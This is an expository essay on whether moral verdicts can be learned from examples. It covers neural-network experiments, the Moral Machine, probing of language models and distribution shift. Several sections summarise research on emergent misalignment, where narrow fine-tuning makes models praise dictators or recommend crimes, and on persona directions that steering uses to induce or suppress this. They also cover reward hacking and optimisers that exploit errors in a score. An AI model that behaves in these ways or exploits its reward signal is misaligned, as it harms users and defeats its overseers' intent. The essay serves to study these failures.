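Jonathan Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's early network, which learned from 22 cases. For example, "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" was permissible, but "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" was not. The network then did fairly well on 38 new cases.

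The network could become biased for or against one sex if the training cases for Jack and Jill did not match. Such examples fit "permissible for Jack" as well as they fit "permissible", and nothing in the network's design marked the agent's name as irrelevant. Most people would ignore the name without being told to. The network also could not give a principle or a reason for its classifications.

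In later work, Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. He built the cases from two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences, and fed them to the network one phrase at a time. The network learned much faster when he also gave it verdicts on the unfinished cases, and some networks could not learn without them. The intended verdicts allowed letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but forbade killing for the same reason. The training set had four cases of each sort, and the network gave the intended verdict on all 66 new ones.

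Guarini then examined what the network had learned. The bare case "Jill kills Jack" was not in its training data, but the network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless placeholder and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Its internal activity showed a similar pattern, with features such as killing and revenge moving a case towards one side and features such as self-defence moving it towards the other. By one measure of distance, killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output classified it as impermissible.

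Guarini argues that this would be hard to explain if "killing to escape a burden" counted only as an indivisible whole. It makes more sense if killing always counts against an act and escaping a burden always counts for it, though how strongly each counts can vary. A network given no principles therefore learned something like a weighing rule, which is awkward for Dancy's view.

Such a rule might still be long. Guarini calls a list of conditions "surveyable" if it is short enough for someone to use in practical reasoning, also a key idea in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He allows that there might be too many conditions to survey that strengthen or weaken a consideration, but thinks a principle could still hold if it stated only whether the consideration counts for or against. But to predict verdicts, a learner also needs the strengths, and she may need a great many examples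 to learn them if they follow no pattern.

The experiment is also weak evidence about how orderly human verdicts are. Guarini chose both the intended verdicts and the 18 building blocks, so the network was learning one philosopher's answers to cases he had already divided into parts.

### Fifteen million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from many more people. Visitors chose whether a driverless car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used ideas about how children learn moral theories to model judgements about such cars. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) asked what simple models of the Moral Machine decisions miss.

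They used the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. There were 20 kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. Their basic model gives each kind a value, adds up the values on each side, and subtracts a penalty if saving a side means swerving and another if that side is crossing illegally. It contains only 22 numbers. They compared it with simpler and more complicated models on dilemmas that the models had not seen:

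| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two penalties alone | 63.0% |
| The values of the 20 characters alone | 71.9% |
| Both together (22 numbers) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts and combinations of up to three conditions | 76.8% |
| A neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers | 76.8% |
| Looking up the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

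No model that gives one answer per dilemma can beat the last row, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Guessing would get half of the decisions right, and a model with 22 numbers achieves about 84 per cent of the possible improvement over that. Adding all of Agrawal and colleagues' later exceptions raises this to 88 per cent. More exceptions could explain some of the remaining gap, but part of it is artificial, because the look-up table was built from the same decisions it was predicting and could fit their chance variation too.

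These averages hide some large errors. In the basic model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally could together outweigh the difference in value between a person and an animal. For one dilemma of this kind, the model predicted that 70 per cent of people would make a choice that only 30 per cent of the 2,541 respondents made. Adding the rule "save humans before animals" corrected this, but the model then mispredicted dilemmas involving criminals. People were less inclined to put criminals before animals, so the rule needed an exception for them.

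Agrawal and colleagues found these errors by comparing the simple model with the neural network rather than with the raw data. The simple model's biggest disagreements with the data were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. The 99.4 per cent figure almost certainly reflects a fault in the data. A learner who added a disjunct for every surprising verdict would have added one for this verdict too. A long list of apparent exceptions therefore does not by itself show that the planner's rule is long.

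They then recruited about 2,000 new volunteers to check three of the exceptions. When the choice was between a person and a dog, volunteers saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other people. They tended to be more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards children who did so with an adult, although one of the four predicted differences did not appear. When there was no crossing signal, they treated a man or an overweight person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. The exceptions seem to be real, and each can be stated in one sentence.

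However, they fit in a sentence only with the right vocabulary. Agrawal and colleagues point out that "humans against animals" is at least as complex as a combination of 20 conditions when stated in terms of the separate characters. When data were scarce, the neural network did better with this contrast among its inputs, but with enough decisions it did equally well without it. A learner can therefore build a missing concept from examples, but it needs more of them than a learner that is given the concept. The network also did worse than the 22-number model on small samples and better only on large ones.

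The 22 numbers describe many people's combined verdicts rather than any one person's plan. Combining verdicts can hide simple individual plans, as it did with Andy and Greta, so much of the 20 per cent of decisions that even the look-up table misses may follow patterns within each person's verdicts. Newer work often pools people too. For example, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats the combined answers of 132 people as those of one respondent.

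### Who chooses the features?

In all these experiments, the experimenters had already decided which facts a case would contain. The islanders differed by group and clothing. In the Moral Machine, 42 numbers describe a dilemma completely, and none of them represents a promise, a friendship or anything the pedestrians did on earlier days. The Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied the six contrasts that improved the basic model. Researchers who start from written descriptions of everyday situations may simplify them too. For instance, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) keeps only situations that involve a single underlying moral norm.

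The experiments therefore give good evidence that a compact rule can capture verdicts once somebody has picked out a few relevant features. They give much less evidence about cases like Kirchin's chocolate story, where nobody has said beforehand which facts matter. If each further fact about the child can change the effect of the others, a model restricted to a few features will look accurate only because the experimenter left the other facts out.

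*Morality is Contextual* (2025) starts from the verdicts instead. It groups scenarios by how people judged them, then asks a language model, without giving it any moral labels, to suggest factual yes/no features that the scenarios in one group share and the others lack. This is a direct search for the shape that McDowell thought might not exist, and the researchers can test the suggested features on held-out scenarios. But the language model has learned from human writing which similarities people tend to notice, so finding a short description of a group shows only that the description is short in human vocabulary.

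## Do language models contain a compact feature for moral verdicts?

A language model that can suggest what a group of acts has in common must represent that information internally, and researchers have begun to look for it. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. If we again treat such a list as a position in space, the simplest feature to look for is a direction that runs from bad acts to good ones, whatever the acts are about.

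### Probing and steering

A linear probe reads a label off the hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It labels an act "okay" when

w · h + b > 0

where h is the hidden state, the list of weights w is a direction, and b sets the threshold. Researchers choose w and b to fit some labelled sentences and leave the model itself unchanged. A simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state for bad acts from the average for good ones and use the difference as the direction.

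A probe's accuracy on the sentences used to fit it is almost no evidence of a moral feature. A probe on 2,048 numbers has a VC dimension of 2,049, so it can match practically any labels on 64 sentences, even random ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses these sizes, so only its probes' accuracy on other sentences is useful evidence. There were at most 16 such sentences per category, and even a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent.

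A probe that does well on new sentences shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies the verdict. For example, if every painful act in the sample happens in the rain, a probe for "not okay" may be detecting rain.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is producing an answer, and checks what changes. Ablation instead removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. If behaviour changes, and a random change of the same size to the hidden state has no such effect, the direction has some influence, but this doesn't show what it represents.

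Neither method can show that the rule behind the verdicts is short. If a network had memorised the coin-toss plan, its last layer would still have to turn the hidden state into "okay" or "not okay". A single direction there would therefore separate the permitted cases perfectly, even though the earlier layers stored a million arbitrary entries. We would need correct verdicts on cases the network could not have memorised to show that it had found a short rule. A direction can show how few further examples someone needs to get the verdicts out of a model that already has them.

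### Good and bad of every kind

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found a moral direction by subtracting the average for 48 sentences about harmful acts from the average for 48 about virtuous ones. The positions of 464 other scenarios along this direction correlated with people's average ratings of them. So 96 labelled sentences were enough to extract a useful moral scale from several open models.

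But in the same models, moral value affected ratings that should have nothing to do with it. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Its ratings of objects' prices correlated more strongly with the morality of the act in the sentence (0.73) than with the real prices (0.24). Its moral ratings matched people's closely and barely depended on grammar. When Cho and colleagues ablated the moral direction, the effect of moral value on unrelated ratings went away.

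To find out whether such components are specifically moral, researchers need to compare moral verdicts with verdicts of other kinds. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this in 14 open models. They wrote pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". They then ran the worse phrase through the model, but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, with its output for the better phrase. They measured how much that head mattered by how much the model's answer changed.

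The ten attention heads that seemed most involved in moral judgement in each model had the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for new pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection of labelled moral cases, by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. Adding a single direction to the hidden state shifted every kind of judgement in all 14 models.

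Liga and colleagues also showed that a study can easily mistake a word for a concept. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. In one model, 91 features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts mostly detected the word "morally". Their average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". It rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts when "morally" was added.

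*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single axis that represents both how good something is and whether a statement is true. An axis this general seems to register approval or assent of any kind. The reasons why theft is wrong, or why a shortcut is unwise, must come from other parts of the network. A model could use the axis to express a particular planner's verdicts, but the axis would not encode her standards.

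### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the Betley team's rates for such answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

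The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do harm". If the model already has a feature for harmful conduct in general, strengthening it may be a smaller change than learning to misbehave only in code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) supports this explanation. In the Qwen2.5 models it examined, drawing on an existing "persona" was the easiest way to fit the examples when fine-tuning could alter only a small part of the model. But full fine-tuning on the same data moved the models in the opposite direction along the persona axis.

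Several groups soon found candidates for the feature, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these studies. Edward Turner and colleagues produced models with as few as 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and stayed coherent 99 per cent of the time. Anna Soligo and colleagues then subtracted the average activity for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made a well-behaved model misbehave, and removing it improved models trained on other bad examples.

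Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, tested 1,000 promising ones by steering the model with them, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the usual tests found no misbehaviour.

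Anthropic's "persona vectors" method starts from a trait rather than from misbehaviour. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To find the vector for "evil", researchers tell the model to be evil in one set of conversations and kind in another, then subtract its average activity in the second set from its average activity in the first. Developers can use the vector to monitor whether training is pushing a model towards the trait, or subtract it to counter that push.

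Results from 2026 suggest that these structures exist before the bad training begins. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same responses twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences in the model's activity overlapped heavily across four subjects, including code and sport. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

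These effects are large, but they come from one model, and the removal also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The original contrast also didn't reappear when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on code. The educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining for text associated with those features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

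### One dial or several?

If a single feature controlled misconduct, models in which it was equally strong should misbehave in the same ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

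The average change also varied widely between models, from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low figure may be due more to the fine-tuning method than to anything about morality, because the method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenged the idea that the direction is shared. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In one Olmo model, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28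 per cent.

They also found that the further a question was from the training examples in the original model's hidden states, the less harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. That figure probably exaggerates how predictable individual answers are, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions and uses the best layer. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned particular answers would be afterwards. If fine-tuning had only reversed a single verdict in the model, the misbehaviour would not fade with distance in this way.

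Soligo's and Nadaf's misaligned models were mostly trained on advice, and the Olmo results suggest that directions agree well within that format. Nadaf's shared structure did include code, but it came from telling a model who was speaking rather than from training it on code. The evidence therefore supports a small family of related directions better than a single universal one.

### Inconsistent answers

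If a model's moral verdicts change with the wording of a question, it seems less likely to contain a stable feature for them. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas. In their first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change the decision even though the physical act stayed the same. People showed no such bias towards "yes" or "no", according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

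A model can give inconsistent answers even if it has a perfectly stable verdict inside. Let v be the strength of its verdict in favour of acting, and let c be a constant push towards "no". It answers "yes" to "Should I act?" when v is greater than c, and "yes" to "Should I refrain?" when −v is greater than c. When v lies between −c and c, it answers "no" to both. We can recover the verdict by subtracting the second score from the first:

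(v − c) − (−v − c) = 2v

The yes–no bias could therefore arise when the model turns the feature into an answer. The preference for inaction, however, favours refraining under either wording, so it does not cancel out across the two. If that preference is part of the verdict itself, the model has a feature that differs systematically from people's moral judgments.

### Probes that fail, and separate domains

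Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark in six models. A probe trained on deontology (duties) worked partly on questions about virtue. But a probe trained on everyday moral judgements did barely better than chance on questions about justice, though its predictions were just as confident. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent ethics along a single good–bad dimension.

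This appears to contradict the finding that one direction moves every kind of verdict. But the probes may be at fault, because later checks showed that they relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) shows how serious a reliance on wording can be, though its probe distinguishes two styles of moral reasoning rather than verdicts. The probe scored at least 90 per cent on three of four sources left out of its training, but failed on the fourth, where questions in both styles begin in nearly the same way. On examples rewritten to remove the usual clues, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a simple keyword search.

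A probe that has learned "good act, described in this template" will fail on a new template even if the model's verdict is clear. Liga's paired phrases largely avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about whether verdicts share a direction. But the phrases are short, and people agreed about which version was better, so hard cases could work differently.

Other studies find a different direction for each moral domain. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a direction each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* adds liberty and finds an average cosine of 0.26 between the six directions, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and topic. At that level of similarity, the average of the six directions accounts for about 38 per cent of each one, and the rest is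 specific to the domain.

However, those six probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. They detect that a sentence is about loyalty, whether it describes a betrayal or a sacrifice. A model could therefore have six directions for the subject and one for the verdict. Liga and colleagues found something close to this. When they asked which standard was at stake, the models ranked the right one highest 81 to 92 per cent of the time, but the same heads produced the verdict whichever standard was at stake. Removing the information about the subject weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models.

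In the OLMo study, the directions for the two conflicting domains in a dilemma accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma itself. If verdicts about Kirchin's chocolate depend on such combinations, knowing the separate directions for kindness and fairness may not help much. The finer details of people's moral categories are also hard to recover from hidden states. When Li and colleagues tried to predict people's ten-part ratings of acts this way, a linear probe explained only 26 per cent of the variation, even with the best of their models.

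### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach a model, Delphi, moral judgement directly by training it on about 1.7 million human judgements. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the project. By the formula for short descriptions, 1.7 million consistent examples would be enough to learn a rule of about 120,000 bits with 95 per cent accuracy. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi agrees with people about 90 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may come from disagreement among people, which more training could not remove.

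Delphi could take context into account. It rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". It did worse on acts that might be illegal. Its developers complain that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might.

Some of Delphi's mistakes were more orderly than they look. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, spending $15,000 or $15 million okay, and spending $15 billion wasteful. These four answers fit a rule with a single, absurdly high threshold, which a few examples between $15,000 and $15 million could have corrected. The racist and sexist statements that visitors got Delphi to produce within days of its release were more worrying, because nobody can list in advance all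 the phrases that might produce them.

The project also gives evidence about why so many labels might be necessary. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* compared classifying situations by moral domain with classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The moral classifiers did much worse on new examples than on their training examples, while the review classifier showed no comparable gap. The paper attributes this gap to one moral label covering situations with very different meanings. But *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that once Delphi had its initial training, only 100 further examples for each part of ETHICS were enough for it to outperform two language models without that initial training.

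### Three readings of a direction

A direction that separates okay acts from forbidden ones might represent a planner's verdict property, what people generally approve of, or the attitude of a character the model is playing. In ordinary cases the three coincide, since most planners forbid cruelty, most people disapprove of it, and a helpful assistant avoids it.

Cho's direction fits the second reading at least as well as the first, because the ratings it tracked were averages over many people. The directions behind emergent misalignment seem closer to the third. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad advice, the models sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in three models and found that between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation.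 The main dimension ran from ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near one end. In the model they could check, the dimensions were nearly the same before it was trained as an assistant.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a result that counts against the third reading. Models fine-tuned on insecure code became less harmful as questions moved further from that code, while models told to act evil did not. Fine-tuning is therefore not the same as telling a model to act evil, though it might still bring out a villainous character mainly on subjects like those in the training examples.

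The vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters could help distinguish the readings. Researchers would give a model some of her verdicts and find the direction that best fits them. They would then present new cases on which she and the town disagree, first with the model playing an honest adviser and then with it playing a villain. Finally, they would steer the model along the direction and ask what she permits, what most people approve of, and what the model itself recommends.

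| What the direction represents | Reading when she forbids what the town permits | Effect of playing a villain | Answers that steering changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her verdict property | Forbidden | None | What she permits |
| General approval | Permitted | None | What most people approve of |
| The model's character | Depends on the character | Follows the villain | What the model recommends |

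Researchers have already run two parts of this experiment. Nadaf changed the speaker and kept the words fixed, while Liga and colleagues changed the act and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. Neither study included a planner who disagrees with most people. Liga's results suggest a fourth outcome, in which the direction follows whichever standard the question asks about and steering changes all three answers. Researchers would then have to look for the planner's standards in the earlier layers that feed the direction.

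### What pretraining has already paid for

The OLMo probes give unusually direct evidence that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed later. The researcher fitted them at successive stages of pretraining, using 64 labelled sentences per domain each time. Their average accuracy rose from 51 per cent before pretraining, which is no better than guessing, to 73 per cent after 1,000 steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. Since the number of labels stayed the same, the improvement came from the model. These probes recognised moral subjects rather than verdicts, but pretraining may well reduce the number of labels needed for verdicts too.

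Suppose that one of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's study, or its reverse, already matched a planner's verdicts. A learner would then have to choose among 4.2 million rules, and the formula for finite classes gives 365 examples for 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. This is far fewer than Delphi's 1.7 million, but only because the model has already processed an enormous amount of text.

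The quick recovery of misaligned models is evidence for the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misbehaviour from a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. That figure calls for some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found equally sudden recoveries in its own experiments and traced them largely to differences in the length of the training responses.

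Pretraining helps less when the planner disagrees with most people. Suppose the vegetarian disagrees with the town in 3 per cent of cases, and one existing feature marks all of them. To be right about 95 per cent of those cases, the learner must keep her overall error to 0.15 per cent or less, which takes about 12,200 random examples by the formula. She would need far fewer if she could ask about the subjects on which the vegetarian is likely to disagree. Pretraining would not reduce the number of examples needed for the coin-toss plan unless the list had appeared in the training text.

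## What happens in circumstances unlike the examples?

The guarantees of learning theory hold only if new cases turn up in the same proportions as the training examples. Someone who learned a planner's verdicts in peacetime may have to apply them in a war. Such a difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift, and it can make a negligible mistake serious.

### A disjunct the learner never saw

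Suppose Joe forbids taking other people's boats without asking, but permits it during a flood in order to reach someone who is stranded. This exception is one disjunct of his verdict property, and it covers 1 in 100,000 of the circumstances from which a learner's examples come. The chance that 10,000 examples include even one such case is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. A learner who never sees one will probably forbid taking the boat, since Joe forbade it in every similar case she saw. This mistake adds only 0.001 percentage points to her error, and a test on 59 fresh verdicts would almost certainly miss it. If the town then floods and these circumstances come to make up 20 per cent of the total, her error can rise by 20 percentage points.

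She could collect more examples of the same kind, but she would need about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the exception once. In general, a shift that makes no circumstance more than K times as common multiplies her error by at most K. The flood makes Joe's exception 20,000 times as common. To be sure of 95 per cent accuracy after any shift of that size, she must get her error down to 0.00025 per cent beforehand, so the class of conjunctions that needed 500 examples now needs 10 million. If floods never occurred in training, no K is large enough. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) points out that a learner may then do arbitrarily badly even with infinite data.

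A rare disjunct does no harm if the learner's rule already covers it. The no-pain plan, for example, works equally well in a flood. Likewise, if Joe permits taking the boat because he gives more weight to a life than to property, a learner who has seen him do the same in fires and car accidents may judge the flood correctly the first time. The danger comes from exceptions that the learner couldn't infer from the rest of the sample.

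### Exceptions that a learner can only memorise

Feldman (2019) proposes a theory of exceptions of that kind in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. He wanted to explain why successful image classifiers fit almost all their training examples, including the mislabelled ones. In his model, the cases fall into many small groups, such as pictures of one bird species from a similar angle against a similar background. A few groups are common and most are rare, and the labels of other groups don't help a learner predict the label of a rare one.

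Suppose a learner has *n* examples, exactly one of which comes from a certain group. The group might make up about 1 in *n* of all cases, in which case she may well meet it again, or it might be so rare that she never will. She can't tell which from a single example, so to avoid missing the groups that matter she has to memorise the examples from the very rare groups too. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on the whole sample, but would probably have got it wrong without that example.

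Feldman puts a price on not doing so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples she gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the likely frequency of a group that appeared once. He works out a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones from their group. With ten possible labels, a learner who doesn't memorise these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15 per cent.

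We can apply the same frequencies to verdicts by supposing that a coin toss settles whether each group of acts is okay. About 17 per cent of new cases come from groups the learner has never seen, so even if she memorises every example, she is wrong about 8.5 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of examples lowers her error rate only to about 6 per cent. If there are five million groups instead of 50,000, and she has the original 50,000 examples, her error rate is about 21 per cent.

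If exceptions to moral rules are like this, a strong preference for short rules is a mistake, because it leads the learner to discard the verdicts it most needs to remember. But some odd verdicts are errors, as in the Moral Machine dilemma where nearly everyone seemed to spare the pets. Feldman's theory supports memorising a lone surprising verdict only when the verdict is more likely to be right than wrong.

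Nobody has shown that moral exceptions fit the model. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from image collections significantly reduced accuracy, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. Many moral exceptions are also alike. "Unless it saves a life" applies to promises, lies and property, so a learner who learns it in one area has some reason to expect it in another.

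*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised cases can also help a learner with new combinations of rare features. A learner who has memorised one exception for floods and another for urgent medicine might correctly judge a case that involves both. This works only if each exception still counts in the same direction when the two occur together, which believers in shapelessness would doubt.

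### Searching for high scores

An agent that uses a learned score to choose its acts can itself cause a distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this explanation for reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving what its designers intended. Searching for high scores leads to answers that the training data did little to constrain.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 acts is terrible but gets the highest score by mistake. An agent that considers 1,000 random acts and takes the one with the highest score will choose a terrible act about 1 per cent of the time. The chance rises to 63 per cent if it considers 100,000 acts and to over 99.99 per cent if it considers a million, even though the score's average accuracy is the same in each case.

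Some errors are harmless even under heavy optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which still ranks the options correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on training. In the most familiar harmful kind, a bad answer outscores the best one, but a bad answer with a middling score can also slow progress, because the model may get stuck near it.

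A rule that only sorts acts into okay and not okay gives an agent less to exploit than a score does. An agent that picks at random among the acts an accurate rule permits will seldom pick one that the rule permits by mistake. But agents usually have other goals, and one that looks for the most profitable permitted act will tend to find these mistakes, since fraud and theft often pay better than honest work.

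### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when a score omits something people care about. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. The agent maximises a score that includes only some of the attributes. If its optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could still raise its score by moving resources from that attribute to one that the score includes.

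One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

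Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes total value below any given level, under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They don't guarantee that anyone is worse off than at the start, because the omitted attribute may reach its minimum before much harm is done. They also exclude any value function with a lower bound, although optimisation can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

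Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, fully optimising the score leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible for many of the goods on Frankena's list, such as freedom.

A learner who knew every feature in a weighing plan could still go wrong if it had the weights wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

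Cross and colleagues also consider a training process with a guarantee much like those of learning theory. The guarantee is that the learned score differs from the true one by more than α in less than a fraction β of sampled states. They prove that however small α and β are, some score meets this condition and yet leads an unlimited optimiser to the worst possible outcome. They construct this score by adding a spike to the true one at the worst state. The spike is too narrow to matter in a sample, but the optimiser chooses that state because the spike gives it the highest score.

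The proof assumes a bounded, continuous world, continuous scores, and a sampling process that gives no single state a positive probability. In a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, one wrong entry is enough to make a score bad. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such scores exist, and that the one in their proof is not natural. We would need to know which scores a learner's training favours to say how likely it is to end up with a bad one. They suggest a preference for simplicity, but note that its effects depend on the choice of programming language.

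### What researchers have measured

The closest practical equivalent of a learned verdict property is a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences and use to score a language model's answers. According to *reWordBench* (2025), leading reward models achieve at least 95 per cent accuracy on a standard benchmark, but many do worse than chance after researchers transform the inputs in ways that should make no difference. The models became more robust when researchers trained them to give similar scores to paraphrases.

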